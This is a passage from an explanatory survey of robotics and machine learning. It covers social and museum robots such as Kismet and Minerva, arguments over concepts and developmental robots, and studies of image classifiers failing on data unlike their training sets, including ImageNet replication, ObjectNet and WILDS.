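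Faster hardware helped, but it was not enough. Moravec predicted that by about 2020, robots with computers running ten billion instructions a second would do almost any simple chore. Ordinary computers passed that speed well before 2020, but such robots did not exist by then.

The paradox may also arise partly because the adult tasks were closed and the toddler's were open. Draughts has fixed rules and pieces, unlike a toddler's living room. Adult reasoning was also hard to program outside such fixed settings, as Winograd's councilmen and MYCIN's cholera patient showed.

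### What Kismet computed

In the 1990s Brooks's group moved from robots modelled on insects to robots modelled on people. Its humanoid, Cog, had a head, arms and a torso. Brooks, Ferrell and colleagues (1998) named four themes for the work: development, social interaction, embodiment and the integration of different abilities. Cynthia Breazeal, a member of the group, built Kismet, a robot head with large eyes and movable ears and lips, to study social exchange. Visitors could say or do what they liked.

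Kismet's programmers named some of its internal variables after drives and emotions. Brooks (2002) explains in *Flesh and Machines* that the one for loneliness fell only when the robot detected a human face. When it was high, the vision program gave skin colour more weight than the bright colours of toys, so the eyes tended to jump to a face. Hands have the same colour but usually fill less of the image, so they attracted the eyes less. As loneliness rose, Kismet's emotional state moved away from happiness, and something waved close to its face was more likely to make it display fear or anger. Eventually Kismet would not look at a toy even if nothing else was in view.

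Kismet classified the intonation of a voice, for example as praise or scolding, and answered in babble. It did not understand words, so it would presumably have shown a pleased expression even at a warning if the speaker's voice was warm and approving.

Visitors read a lot into the robot Kismet. According to Brooks, people brought in off the street treated it in some of the ways they would treat a dog. Even students who had programmed it found its camera recalibration unsettling, because its eyes swept from one extreme to the other and its face went blank. The sociologist Sherry Turkle, a sceptic, found herself competing with another visitor for the attention of the robot Cog and was shaken by her own reaction.

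A $100 doll suggests how little a machine has to do to get such a response. Jim Lynch, who designed the electronics for the doll, My Real Baby, had a prototype on his desk when it began to cry for its bottle. Although he could have switched it off, he went out to ask his colleagues for a bottle and hurried back before he realised what he was doing. He knew what was inside the doll, so his reaction can't be evidence that it understood anything. Visitors' reactions to Kismet can't be evidence that it understood them either.

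Kismet kept an exchange going without its designers fixing what the other person would do, because almost any response from the robot was acceptable and the visitor made sense of it. MYCIN relied on its doctor in a similar way. When a robot has to fetch the right medicine, a patient who is charmed by it can't help it in this way.

### RHINO and Minerva

Museum tour-guide robots had a definite job among strangers. RHINO gave tours of the Deutsches Museum in Bonn for six days in mid-1997. Burgard, Cremers and colleagues (1999) report in *Experiences with an Interactive Museum Tour-Guide Robot* that attendance rose by more than 50% and that thousands of people controlled the robot over the web. The rise in attendance was probably due more to the robot's novelty than to its skill. RHINO drove 18.6 kilometres in about 47 hours and had six collisions.

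Its successor, Minerva, worked at the Smithsonian's National Museum of American History in 1998. Carnegie Mellon University's *Tourguide Robot Developed At Carnegie Mellon Will Debut At Smithsonian's National Museum* (1998) announced that it would run from 24 August to 5 September in an exhibition of more than 400 objects. *MINERVA* (Thrun, Bennewitz and colleagues, 1999) reports that in two weeks the robot travelled more than 44 kilometres, at up to 1.63 metres a second, and interacted with thousands of people. Another version of the abstract by Thrun and colleagues gives more than 50,000 people. That would be about eight people a minute over 13 eight-hour days, so most interactions must have been very short.

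RHINO and Minerva depended on maps, unlike Allen and Herbert. RHINO's team supplied its map beforehand, including glass cases and low metal bars that its sensors could miss. Minerva learned its map from sensor readings, but somebody first had to drive it around the museum. The teams also chose the exhibits and prepared what the robots would say about them. The museums stayed largely as they were, and nobody controlled where visitors stood.

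Thrun, Beetz and colleagues (2000) attribute Minerva's approach to explicit representations of uncertainty. Shakey recorded a single position for itself, whereas Minerva assigned a probability to every position on its map. It updated these probabilities with each new sensor reading *z*:

P(position | *z*) ∝ P(*z* | position) × P(position).

Suppose the robot assigns a 50% probability each to being in hall A and hall B, and then detects a pillar. If it would detect one 80% of the time in A and 20% of the time in B, the probability of A rises to 80%. When the robot moves, it shifts the probabilities to match the movement and spreads them out a little, because its wheels may have slipped. One wrong reading therefore does less harm than a false entry in Shakey's list.

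A crowd could still mislead the robot by hiding the walls. RHINO's software compared each distance reading with the map and ignored readings that were much too short, since these probably came from people. It therefore treated visitors as noise when finding its way, although a separate program used the same readings to avoid hitting them. Minerva responded to visitors a little more. If they blocked its path for too long, its face changed from a smile to a frown and its voice became sterner, which often got them to move.

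RHINO was deployed for six days and Minerva for two weeks, both short periods by commercial standards and both with their developers involved. Moravec found that customers routinely rejected a robot that worked flawlessly for a month and then got stuck in a corner or lost its way, but tolerated such a failure after six good months, which "earned a sick day".

### Kirsh's objection

The cognitive scientist David Kirsh wrote *Today the earwig, tomorrow man* in 1987 as a reply to Brooks, and the journal *Artificial Intelligence* published it next to Brooks's paper four years later. Kirsh (1991) considers the claim that 97% of human activity needs no concepts, and accepts that much of it needs none. For example, a person doing a jigsaw puzzle can try a piece, see where it sticks and try another. The pieces on the table provide enough information to choose the next move, and placing a piece correctly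 never prevents a later one from fitting.

Making tea for guests is different because the host can't rely only on what is visible in the kitchen. The host has to know how many people are in the next room, count out the cups, and arrange the tray so that it can be carried safely to the parlour. Kirsh's other examples include predicting what somebody else will do, following advice and rearranging a refrigerator to fit in a new pot.

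By a concept, Kirsh means the ability to recognise a property that several things share and to consider that other things might have it too. He imagines a robot that finds Coke cans by a streak of red and a shiny round surface. It can't pick up a coffee cup, because the cup has neither. The engineers can add a layer for cups and then another for flyswatters, but then the engineers are the ones who notice what the objects have in common. This is the third premise of the dead-end argument, applied to behaviours instead of facts. (Herbert looked for can-like shapes with a laser, so it may have done better with a plain mug than Kirsh's imaginary robot would.)

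Kirsh also notes that Brooks's approach assumes a benign world, in which a wrong move seldom does permanent harm. A robot that reaches for an empty can and misses can try again, but spilling a glass of red wine on a pale carpet does lasting damage. Kirsh's example of a door detector depends on further hidden assumptions. It may recognise every door in a building by two corners in the right arrangement, but only while the robot stays upright and nobody installs a new kind of door. Dreyfus, who welcomed Brooks's rejection of internal models, similarly complained that the robots responded only to fixed features of their surroundings. Brooks's robots worked outside the microworld but still relied on regularities that somebody had chosen in advance.

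Brooks heard objections like Kirsh's so often that he gave them a heading, "But It Can't Do X". He replied that nobody complains that a medical expert system can't climb mountains, and that an elephant is worth studying even though it doesn't play chess. He admitted that his group hoped to solve the whole problem eventually, and asked to be allowed to work step by step, as other AI researchers were. That request is fair, but Winograd could have made it for SHRDLU. Brooks conceded that both camps had only "vague hopes" that their methods would generalise.

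Toto, a later robot, overcame part of this objection because it could remember places it could not see, even though it was a subsumption robot. It recognised walls, corridors and clutter, and each landmark it found was represented by a new behaviour in its network, linked to those for neighbouring landmarks. When someone pressed a button for a destination, activity spread from that landmark through the links and guided the robot there. Brooks never ruled out this kind of memory. *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective* quotes a passage in which he allowed "representations which are partial models of the world".

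The robots bear out Brooks's claim that simple reactions can keep a machine moving safely among people in an unprepared office, but they give little support to the claim about 97% of human activity. In 1990 he listed getting more than a dozen behaviours to cooperate as an unsolved problem, and in *Challenges for Complete Creature Architectures* he acknowledges that nothing built by then had come close to the field's dreams.

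RHINO and Minerva are evidence for internal models, since they needed maps to lead visitors between exhibits. But a map of walls can't represent that a can and a cup are both for drinking, so it is not a concept in Kirsh's sense. His claim that a household robot would need concepts went untested, because none of these robots was given a task like making a midnight snack or laying a tray for guests.

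## What a freely interacting robot would need: proposals from 1990 on

According to the dead-end argument, a robot capable of free interaction needs a different design, but the argument doesn't establish which one. Since about 1990, several researchers have tried to identify what existing machines lacked. They usually show that a proposed feature would help, which is much easier than showing that no robot could interact freely without it.

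### Dancing without a goal

In about 1990, shortly before he left AI, David Chapman wrote an informal proposal for a robot that could dance to rock and roll with a partner. He later published it as *Robots That Dance* on his website, Meaningness. He meant the kind of dancing people do at parties, where nobody sets the moves beforehand and each dancer responds to the other. This dancing has no goal to reach, unlike the tasks given to a planner such as STRIPS, which has nothing left to do once it reaches its goal. Chapman thought most everyday activities resemble dancing in this respect.

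Chapman's dancing robot would keep adjusting to the music, to its partner and to the feel of its own body. He compared part of this to a phase-locked loop, a circuit that keeps its own rhythm in time with an incoming one. If the robot sways 0.2 seconds behind its partner and corrects half the remaining gap on each beat, it will be only 0.025 seconds behind after three beats. It would learn new moves by copying a better dancer, badly at first. He also wanted it to have light plastic limbs that bend. Factory arms are rigid to make them accurate, which also makes them heavy and dangerous, but a dancer doesn't need that accuracy. Sensors in a flexible limb could detect much more about a movement than the angles of the joints.

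Demonstrations have been modest. Silverman, Ikegami and colleagues (2012), in *Dancing robots*, report that most dancing robots had used preprogrammed movements or fixed rules. They instead sent pulses timed to the music into a simulated network of nerve cells, which generated the robot's movements in real time. This freed the robot from a fixed routine, but moving to music is easier than interacting with a person because music doesn't react to the robot.

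Chapman himself raised the main objection, that it is hard to tell whether the robot has succeeded if there is no right way to dance. He also noted that dancers borrow gestures from the rest of their lives, and a robot would have no such life to borrow from. To make the project manageable, he was willing to dress the partner in special clothes, hang a contrasting backdrop and fix the robot to a stand, so even this proposal began with some enveloping. He later told Nautilus that he and Phil Agre soon realised they could not yet turn their ideas about apprenticeship into working programs. For a household robot, interaction without a goal matters more for keeping somebody company than for loading a dishwasher.

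### Motives for choosing what to do next

A robot without a fixed task still has to choose its next action. In 1997 the psychologist Steven Pinker wrote that most AI researchers thought "freely behaving robots" would need something like emotions to do so. In *Genes, affect, and reason*, Moss (2016) interprets Pinker as worrying that the possible descriptions of a scene and the possible actions in it would otherwise overwhelm the robot.

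Suppose a kitchen robot scores each action by multiplying how well the action serves a motive by how urgent that motive is. Tidying has an urgency of 0.5, recharging 0.3 and safety 0.1, so the robot wipes the table. When a toddler walks in, the urgency of safety rises to 0.9, and the robot moves a hot pan away from the edge of the stove. The higher urgency can also narrow the robot's search for an action, because the robot then only has to consider actions that might protect the toddler.

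Kismet, which turned away from toys and toward faces as its "loneliness" rose, is the best-known demonstration of emotions in a robot. Moss reports that two of its makers, Cynthia Breazeal and Rodney Brooks, defended such emotions as useful. They conceded that a robot's fear differs from an animal's but denied that it is fake, since it helps the robot set priorities in an unpredictable place.

Moss replies that artificial emotions are emotions in name only, because human emotions grew out of courtship, child-rearing and rivalry for status. He imagines a robot in a playground that calls out, "Stop running, you might get hurt!" A mother understands that running is also fun and good for the child, and weighs this against the risk. Moss thinks a playground full of children would overwhelm the robot. He makes a good case that robots will not feel as people do, but he does not show that they must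 choose badly. A designer could give a robot a motive to let children play, then test whether it struck a sensible balance.

A more serious difficulty is that before anything can raise the alarm, the robot must recognise that a toddler near a hot pan matters and that a toddler near a cold one probably doesn't. Motives can rank the things a robot has found relevant, but they don't explain how it finds them. Dreyfus's objection to Minsky's frames, that a program needs a way to pick the right one, applies here too.

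### Tasks that nobody chose in advance

In *Autonomous Mental Development by Robots and Animals* (2001), Weng, McClelland and colleagues proposed designing a robot's body and a general "developmental program", switching the robot on, and having people raise it. The programmer would not know what the robot's future owners would teach it. Engineers normally choose a task, design a way of representing it and then write a program. Weng and colleagues argued that engineers shouldn't start with a task, because learning may adjust the program's numbers, but the machine can't go beyond the representation it was given.

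Some researchers took encouragement from experiments on ferrets. Experimenters connected the optic nerves of young ferrets to the auditory pathway. The part of the brain that normally handles sound then developed a representation usually found in the visual part, and the animals learned to use it for visual tasks. This suggests that some principles of brain development apply to both sight and sound.

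Their own example was a robot named SAIL. After a person had pushed it along the corridors of a large building, it could drive itself through similar corridors using two cameras. Its trainers also showed it toys and guided its hand to them, and it learned to recognise the toys and reach for them. They encouraged or discouraged its behaviour with a "good" button and a "bad" button. Weng and colleagues give no success rates, and driving along corridors and reaching for toys are a small sample of the jobs an owner might teach.

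In *REAL-X* (2020), Cartoni, Montella and colleagues describe a stricter test, a competition called REAL. A simulated arm spends 20.83 simulated hours, with no task or reward, at a table with up to three objects: a cube, a tomato can and a mustard bottle. The organisers then show it 50 arrangements of the objects, one at a time, and give it 50 seconds to reproduce each. *Intrinsic motivations and open-ended learning* (2019) likens the two phases to childhood and adulthood. In the first phase the arm needs some reason to explore, such as a programmed preference for actions whose results are only partly predictable.

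An object that ends up a distance *d* from its target earns e^(−*cd*) points, with *c* set so that a miss of 10 centimetres earns 0.25. The score halves with every 5 centimetres of distance. Three perfectly placed objects earn 3 points. In the hardest version, the arm receives only camera images, joint angles and touch readings. It has to discover that there are objects, which is difficult before it can move them, and learning to move them is difficult before it can distinguish them.

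Cartoni and colleagues report that their REAL-X programs were the first to do better than chance at moving objects closer to their targets. They began with easier versions, in which the program received the objects' positions, used a ready-made pushing movement or dealt with only one object, and then removed these aids step by step. REAL hides the particular goals, but every goal is an arrangement of the same few objects on the same table, and no people pass by. Of the five things a designer can fix, REAL leaves one partly open. The organisers also deliberately left out the help that children get from parents, so failure at REAL would not show that a robot raised by people must fail.

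### Programs that extend themselves

Kristinn Thórisson, a computer scientist at Reykjavik University, thinks the problem is how people build AI. In *Kristinn Thórisson on constructivist AI* (2014), an interview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he compares the usual researcher to a construction worker who makes every module by hand. The blog Conscious Entities (2010) quotes his warning that basic limitations will probably bring this method to "a grinding halt". He argues that people can put together only so much complexity by hand.

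His alternative, *constructivist AI*, is a system that writes much of its own code and reorganises its own architecture. Suppose a kitchen robot has separate modules for sound and grip, with no link between them. Ordinary learning can improve each module, but if a squeak is the best warning that a wet glass is slipping, an engineer has to connect the two. A constructivist robot would make the connection itself.

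In the early 2010s, AERA, a system from Thórisson's group, learned to take part in a mock television interview by watching people hold them. That goes well beyond a fixed script, although the designers had chosen the kind of encounter. Conscious Entities objects that Thórisson gives no detailed recipe for such systems. A robot that can rewrite the way it learns can also make itself worse at learning, so it needs a component that decides which changes to keep, and a designer has to write that component initially.

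### Development from the simplest movements

The *symbol grounding problem*, which Stevan Harnad named in 1990, is to explain how the symbols in a program's memory, such as CUP, can be connected to real objects. The problem didn't arise for SHRDLU, whose blocks existed only in the program, but it does for a household robot. If the robot's vision program labels something CUP, the gripping program may treat the object as something with a handle, while the speech program treats it as something to drink from. Both will then be wrong about a paper cup full of paint brushes. Kuniyoshi (2019), in *Fusing autonomy and sociality via embodied emergence and development*, argues that such mismatches prevent engineers from building a robust robot out of separate units for recognition, decision and language.

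He accepts that Brooks's layered robots avoided the problem by doing without internal symbols, but doubts that this can lead to thought or conversation. His solution is continuous development, in which a single system would start with the simplest movements and build each new ability on the last, so that its symbols would grow out of things its body could already do. Separate programs for imitation, shared attention and speech, however lifelike, would bring back the problem of joining them.

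Such a system needs a source of first movements. Purely random ones waste time, and preset ones limit what the robot can discover. Kuniyoshi's group connected each motor to a *chaotic map*, a simple formula whose output jumps about without settling:

*f*(*x*) = 1 − α*x*².

With α = 2, a starting value of 0.30 leads to about −0.80 after six steps, while 0.31 leads to about −0.25, so small differences quickly grow into new movements.

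One of the group's robots had twelve legs on springs, arranged symmetrically around its body. Each leg had its own map, which took the leg's angle as input and set the force on it. The maps had at most weak, symmetrical links to one another, which specified no gait. But each push moved the whole body, which changed the angles of the other legs. Within a few seconds the legs fell into a regular pattern and the robot walked. When it hit a wall, the pattern broke up into chaos. About 2.5 seconds later a new pattern emerged, and the robot walked off in another direction. It had no program for walking or avoiding walls and had received no training or reward.

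The group then modelled a human fetus at 32 weeks, with 390 muscles and 3,000 touch sensors, floating in a simulated uterus. An oscillator drove each muscle, much as the maps drove the legs. The resulting sensory input went to a simulated cortex of 2.6 million neurons and 5.3 billion connections. The connections strengthened or weakened depending on the timing of the neurons' signals.

Each learning session lasted 1,000 seconds, after which the researchers stimulated different parts of the body and recorded the cortex's responses. A cortex that had learned in the uterus gave strong, clearly separate responses to different parts. An identical model that had learned lying on a flat surface, as an extreme version of premature birth, gave much weaker and less distinct responses. In fluid, a moving arm produces steady sensations along the arm and disturbs little else, whereas on a hard surface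 a kick also changes the pressure on the back.

The researchers then moved both trained cortices into bodies at 40 weeks, laid the bodies on a flat surface and moved an arm in front of the eyes. The cortex trained in the uterus responded more strongly to the combination of sight, touch and movement. In an earlier, simpler model, jerky limb movements increased first and hand-to-face contact later, as in real fetuses. Both increases were larger when the touch sensors were densest on the face, hands and feet, as they are in people.

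These experiments are good evidence that a body can organise what a system learns, but the systems are very far from doing household tasks. The twelve-legged robot has no destination and no means of carrying a cup. The simulated fetus has never grasped an object, and in the main experiments its cortex only received sensations and did not control the muscles. Kuniyoshi lists emotion, internal organs and much else as still to be added, and presents the model as the very beginning of a developmental scenario. It is unknown whether the later stages would follow, and Bar-Hillel's warning about first steps applies to developmental robots as much as to chess programs.

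### Experience shared with people

If Sally remarks that John likes Zoe but thinks Zoe finds him unsuitable, her listener has to follow what Sally thinks John thinks Zoe thinks. Lee (2020), in *Why AI can't ever reach its full potential without a physical body*, argues that this takes similar experience of life and a sense of oneself, which needs a body with its own point of view. He says a designer can't install that point of view because it would be the designer's own, so the robot has to acquire it as infants do, by learning to control its body, then exploring objects, then copying the people who look after it.

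Sandini, Sciutti and Morasso (2024), of the Italian Institute of Technology in Genoa, apply the idea to robots working with people in *Artificial cognition vs. artificial intelligence for next-generation autonomous robotic agents*. They contrast a chair as a three-dimensional shape with a chair as something to sit on. Their robot would find chairs partly by simulating the act of sitting, and it could use similar simulations to understand people. A robot that had learned how an awkward box shifts in its own hands might predict when the person holding the other end was about to lose hold of it.

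In a later opinion paper, *Mutual human-robot understanding for a robot-enhanced society*, Sandini, Sciutti and Morasso (2025) propose "baby" robots that grow up with their human companions. The rival plan is to mass-produce robots that run on models trained on enormous datasets. These models include vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a verbal instruction into movements. Sandini and colleagues call it hopeless to sample the practically infinite combinations of places, tasks and actions. But a baby robot faces the same combinations with far less data, so it too must generalise from a small sample. The researchers consider both plans decades from practical use.

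Shared experience surely helps, but it is hard to say how much of it a robot needs. People work well with guide dogs, whose bodies and lives are very different from their own, and a midwife can do the job well without having given birth. Sandini and colleagues also cite a test in which judges took the language model GPT-4.5 for a human in over 70% of cases. They reply that talking is not the same as skilled movement. That is true, but it doesn't defend Lee's argument, because his example was a conversation. Lee can still point out that a short test is weak evidence about the long relationships he had in mind.

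### ISEED in an office and at a conference

The same institute has since shown a developmental design to the public. Pasquali, Rea and colleagues (2026), in *ISEED*, describe a robot head with cameras and a microphone, mounted on a motionless torso. It has no task, but looks around for faces and monitors five things: the number of faces, whether anyone is looking back, movement, light and sound. When one of these differs enough from its recent average, the program ends one "episode" and starts another. Once a day, it groups similar stored episodes without human labels.

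The head watched an open-plan office for 24 hours over four days and recorded 449 episodes. At a conference, it recorded 2,304 episodes in 15 hours over three days. In both places, it formed two groups, which the researchers identified as lively and calm.

Pasquali and colleagues then checked whether the group assigned to an episode at the time matched the one it received after the daily sorting. In the office, agreement rose from 23% on the second day to 93% on the fourth. The match between each episode and what the program expected at that hour rose from 24% to 96%. At the conference, agreement was 83% and then 73%, but the match with expectations fell from 26% to 8%. They attribute this to the more variable surroundings and to different recording hours from day to day.

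These figures measure how consistently ISEED grouped episodes, not whether the groups were correct. A program that put every episode in the same group every day would score 100%. ISEED's groups were more informative than that, since they separated busy scenes from quiet ones, but a simple sound meter could make some of the same distinctions. What ISEED learned also did not yet affect its behavior. The people around it behaved freely, but the robot hardly interacted with them beyond turning to look.

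The episodes also passed through two networks that other researchers had already trained on video and sound. Pasquali and colleagues say that growing every robot from scratch is unfeasible, and regard pretraining as a kind of "evolutionary background". This concession brings the two plans closer together. They then differ in how much a robot still has to learn in the home where it works, which engineers can measure.

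### Two arguments that no such robot is possible

In *Machine as a Part of the Human Consciousness and Culture*, the Finnish psychologist Timo Järvilehto (2001) argues that any robot's freedom is an illusion. He reasons that builders must have some idea of a robot's surroundings to choose its parts and connect them to the world, so they determine its environment in advance, at least roughly, and describe it from a human point of view. When the robot does something they didn't intend, they call it a malfunction. "A creative machine is a broken machine," he writes. He adds that real cooperation requires a shared history, and that no robot shares the three billion years of life that led to human beings.

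Builders limit what a robot can detect, and a robot without a gas sensor may never notice a leak. But they don't determine what will appear in front of its camera, just as evolution fixed which wavelengths people can see but not what they look at. Thórisson, in *Machines with Autonomy & General Intelligence*, similarly compares the basic drives a designer gives a machine to those evolution gave animals. AlphaZero found chess moves that nobody had programmed, and nobody considered this creativity a malfunction. Järvilehto's argument was mainly about machine consciousness, and a robot could clear a table without sharing human history.

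In *An argument for the impossibility of machine intelligence* (2021), Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith argue that existing mathematics can't produce a machine as capable as an ant in a natural environment. They begin with the *phase space* of a system, which has one dimension for each variable needed to describe it. A steam engine's phase space is fixed, but a child's grows because learning to swim or play tag adds new variables. Any mathematical model needs a fixed set of variables, so it becomes inaccurate when new ones appear.

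They add that a steam engine is *ergodic*. Over a long enough period, it spends time in each region of its phase space in proportion to the region's size, so a long record of its behavior is a fair sample. Children in a playground can change their game at any moment for countless reasons, so a record of their past games is not a fair sample of future ones. If so, training data can never represent the people a robot will meet. Hand-written models fail for the first reason, and learned models fail for both.

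A robot may not need an accurate model of the playground, though. It can move slowly, look again and stop when a child runs in front of it. The twelve-legged robot got away from its wall without any model of walls. The argument about new variables is also weaker than it looks. A new toy adds a variable to a person's description of the room, but a camera that delivers a million numbers per picture still delivers a million when pointed at the toy. The argument is still right that the toy may well lie outside the training distribution. But distribution shift comes in degrees, so its harm has to be measured, and the shift alone does not prove that free interaction is impossible.

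Landgrebe and Smith also made testable claims. They said that machines capable of sustained, spontaneous, human-like conversation were unreachable, and that nobody could model situations such as a self-driving car in downtown San Francisco traffic. Language models now hold long conversations, and driverless taxis carry passengers in San Francisco. They could answer that they predicted eventual failures of a kind people don't make, and such failures do occur. But predicting only occasional failures doesn't show that a useful household robot is impossible.

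### How to test the requirements

Researchers can test most of the proposed ingredients without settling what a robot feels or understands. The fairest tests use situations chosen by someone other than the designers and, where possible, compare the robot with a copy that lacks the ingredient being tested.

| Requirement | Observable test | Nearest result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction with no goal | Strangers dance with the robot and with a copy replaying movements from another session. Do they stay longer with the one that responds? | A robot that moved to the tempo of music |
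| Motives | The doorbell rings, milk spills and a toddler heads for the stairs. Does the robot respond in an order the family accepts? | Kismet's shifts between faces and toys |
| Tasks unknown at design time | An outsider picks the tasks after training has ended. How many does the robot complete? | REAL-X's better-than-chance scores at a simulated table |
| Self-extension | Engineers stop a copy from changing its own architecture. Does it fail at a new kind of task that the original masters? | AERA's mock interviews |
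| Continuous development | One system learns a series of skills without new programming. Does it keep the old ones? | Two kinds of movement in a simulated fetus |
| Shared experience | A robot that has spent months with a family predicts what its members will do next. Does it beat an identical newcomer? | ISEED's lively and calm episodes |

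## Image recognition outside its training data, 2011 to 2026

To put a plate away, a robot first has to recognise it. Shakey's engineers painted its blocks to make recognition easier. When researchers train a program on labelled photographs, nobody has to describe every way a plate can look. But somebody still chooses the photographs, and if all the plates in them lie flat on tables, the program gets no examples of plates standing in a rack. For learned systems, the third premise of the dead-end argument concerns whether a program can recognise things in conditions missing from its training photographs.

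Researchers can test how AI performs outside its training data much more cheaply with pictures than with robots, since a program can process 50,000 new photographs without breaking anything. But the results cover only part of what a robot needs. A robot's mistakes can build up over a sequence of actions, whereas a mistake about one photograph has no effect on the next.

### Training on one collection and testing on another

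By 2011 researchers had a dozen popular collections of photographs, most of them meant to be as varied as possible. Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, complained that these collections had become "closed worlds unto themselves", much as Dreyfus had complained about microworlds. To show this, they trained a program to guess which of the twelve collections a picture came from. It was right 39% of the time, against 8% for random guessing. When the pictures came from five collections and showed nothing but a car, it was right 61% of the time, against 20% by chance. One collection had mostly side views, ImageNet had a lot of racing cars, and in a third, small objects often hid part of the car. Researchers call systematic differences between a collection and the world it is supposed to represent *dataset bias*.

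Torralba and Efros then measured how much this bias mattered. They trained a separate program on each of six collections to pick out pictures containing a car, then tested every program on all six. Their score was average precision, which reaches 100 if a program ranks every picture with a car above every picture without one. The programs averaged 53.4 on their own collections and 27.5 on the others. The program trained on a collection called MSRC could find cars only in that collection.

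Some collections are easier than others, which can make individual results misleading. A program trained on ImageNet to find people scored 20.7 on ImageNet and 33.9 on the other collections, because people were easy to find in two of them. The overall averages for cars don't have this problem, since each collection served as a test equally often.

The experiment is poor evidence about modern neural networks, because its programs were primitive by later standards and each learned about cars from at most 500 pictures that contained one. Torralba and Efros's history of image collections is more relevant today. One early collection showed a hundred household objects against a black background. The next ones used pictures from the internet, which tended to have a single object in the middle, and later ones showed cluttered scenes. Researchers built each collection to correct the faults of earlier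 ones, but each turned out to have its own biases.

### ImageNet, rebuilt

ImageNet became the standard image recognition test of the 2010s. Its main training set has more than a million photographs of a thousand kinds of thing, and by 2018 the best network named the right kind for 83% of the test pictures. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked whether networks would do as well on new pictures by making a second test set in the same way as the first. They took photographs uploaded to the same website, Flickr, at about the same time, and paid online workers to confirm the labels under the original instructions. The 10,000 new pictures should have been about as hard as the old ones.

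Every network did worse on these 10,000 pictures, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best network's accuracy fell from 83% to 72%. With that many pictures, chance could explain only about one point of the drop.

One suspicion was that researchers had spent years tuning their networks to the old test pictures. If so, the newest networks should have lost the most, because they came at the end of all that tuning. In fact they lost slightly less. The results lay close to a straight line:

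new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2.

A network that scored 70% on the old pictures would score about 57.5% on the new ones, and one that scored 80% would score about 68.6%. A 10-point improvement on the old pictures therefore corresponded to an improvement of about 11 points on the new ones.

Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder, and that networks were sensitive to small details of how people select pictures. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) traced most of the drop to a statistical mistake. To match the two sets, Recht and colleagues had used the share of workers who agreed that a picture showed what its label said. With only a few workers per picture, this share depends partly on chance. A doubtful picture that 60% of all workers would accept still gets at least eight yes votes out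 of ten about one time in six. The pool of new candidates had more doubtful pictures, so more of them got in by chance, and the new test was harder than it looked. After Engstrom and colleagues corrected for this, only 3.6 points of the original 11.7-point drop remained unexplained, with a margin of 1.5 points either way.

Even that remainder may arise because the two sets differ in how many pictures have several correct labels, as research cited in *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (Anzaku, 2024) suggests. If a photograph shows a desk with a lamp and a keyboard on it, a network that names one of these objects is marked wrong when the dataset's label names another. The rebuilt ImageNet is therefore weak evidence that networks are brittle, but much better evidence that a network that does well on one set of ordinary photographs will do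 comparatively well on another.

### Household objects in odd positions

Photographs posted online usually show a chair upright, from the front, in a room where chairs belong. A household robot will also encounter chairs lying on their sides. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) built *ObjectNet* to avoid this bias, paying nearly 6,000 people to photograph things in their own homes. A phone app randomly chose the room, the camera angle and one of 50 rotations, and used an animated box to show how the object should be turned. The researchers kept 50,000 pictures of 313 kinds of object, 113 of which also appear in ImageNet.

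On those 113 kinds of object, networks trained on ImageNet scored 40 to 45 points lower than on ImageNet itself. One well-known network, ResNet-152, got 29% right. It recognised 60 to 80% of plungers, safety pins and drills, but fewer than 5% of plates. In a preliminary test, seven people got about 95% right.

Because the app had set the conditions at random, Barbu and colleagues could see which ones lowered accuracy. The gap between the best and worst conditions was about 15 points for backgrounds, 15 for camera angles and 20 for rotations. When they counted only the favourable conditions, accuracy returned to nearly the level seen on ImageNet. This is unusually direct support for the first premise of the dead-end argument, that a restricted system relies on regularities in its data, because performance fell when the experimenters removed those regularities.

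More examples helped less than one might expect. Barbu and colleagues retrained the last layer of ResNet-152 on some of the new pictures. Accuracy on the shared kinds rose from 29% to 39% with 8 pictures of each kind, to 45% with 16, and to only 50% with 64. They suspected that networks would need a different architecture. But they left the earlier layers unchanged, so the result is weak evidence of how a network would perform if it learned from varied pictures from the start.

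Researchers also dispute how much of the drop is due to odd positions. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) reports that accuracy rises by 20 to 30 points if each picture is first cropped to the target object, since many of the pictures contain other things. *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) repeats the argument and still finds a gap of at least 15 points. The cropped figure is a fairer measure of how well the networks recognise single objects, but the uncropped figure is more relevant to a robot, because its camera images will not be cropped in advance.

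### New hospitals, cameras and wheat fields

ObjectNet varied the positions of objects deliberately, and more widely than most homes would. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) gathered ten datasets in which the changes came from ordinary use. One contains images of tissue samples from five hospitals. A network trained to detect tumours was right 93.2% of the time on new samples from the hospitals it had trained on, but 70.3% of the time on samples from a hospital it had not. Another contains photographs from 323 automatic wildlife cameras. On a scale of 0 to 100 that gives rare and common species equal weight, a network's score fell from 47.0 with familiar cameras to 31.0 with new ones, although both groups of cameras photographed wild animals in much the same way.

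Such comparisons can overstate the harm from unfamiliarity if the new place is also inherently harder. For example, a network trained to find wheat heads in European fields may do worse in North America partly because the wheat there grows more densely, which makes the heads harder to tell apart. Koh and colleagues therefore trained a second network on pictures from both places. It scored 63.3 on the same North American pictures, against 49.6 for the network trained only on European fields. Unfamiliarity therefore accounted for at least 13.7 points of the first network's loss.

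Koh and colleagues also tried three training methods designed to make networks depend less on where their data came from. On the tumour images, all three scored lower than ordinary training, between 59.5% and 68.4%. The methods helped on one dataset, online comments about different groups of people, where the best of them raised accuracy on the group with the worst results from 56% to 70%. On the other eight datasets, they made little difference or made results worse.

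All ten WILDS datasets show a loss in performance because Koh and colleagues chose them for it. They also examined changes that made no appreciable difference, such as a change of location in object recognition for self-driving cars, and left them out. WILDS is therefore useful for studying the problem, but it can't be used to estimate how often the problem occurs. The omitted cases are also some evidence against the idea that any departure from the training data ruins a learned system.

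### Shortcuts

At least two causes of the drops have little to do with how hard the pictures are. One is *shortcut learning*, the tendency Mitchell described to get right answers for the wrong reasons. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a network that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospitals, for instance by a metal token that staff had placed in the picture, which helped it guess because some hospitals had far more pneumonia patients than others.

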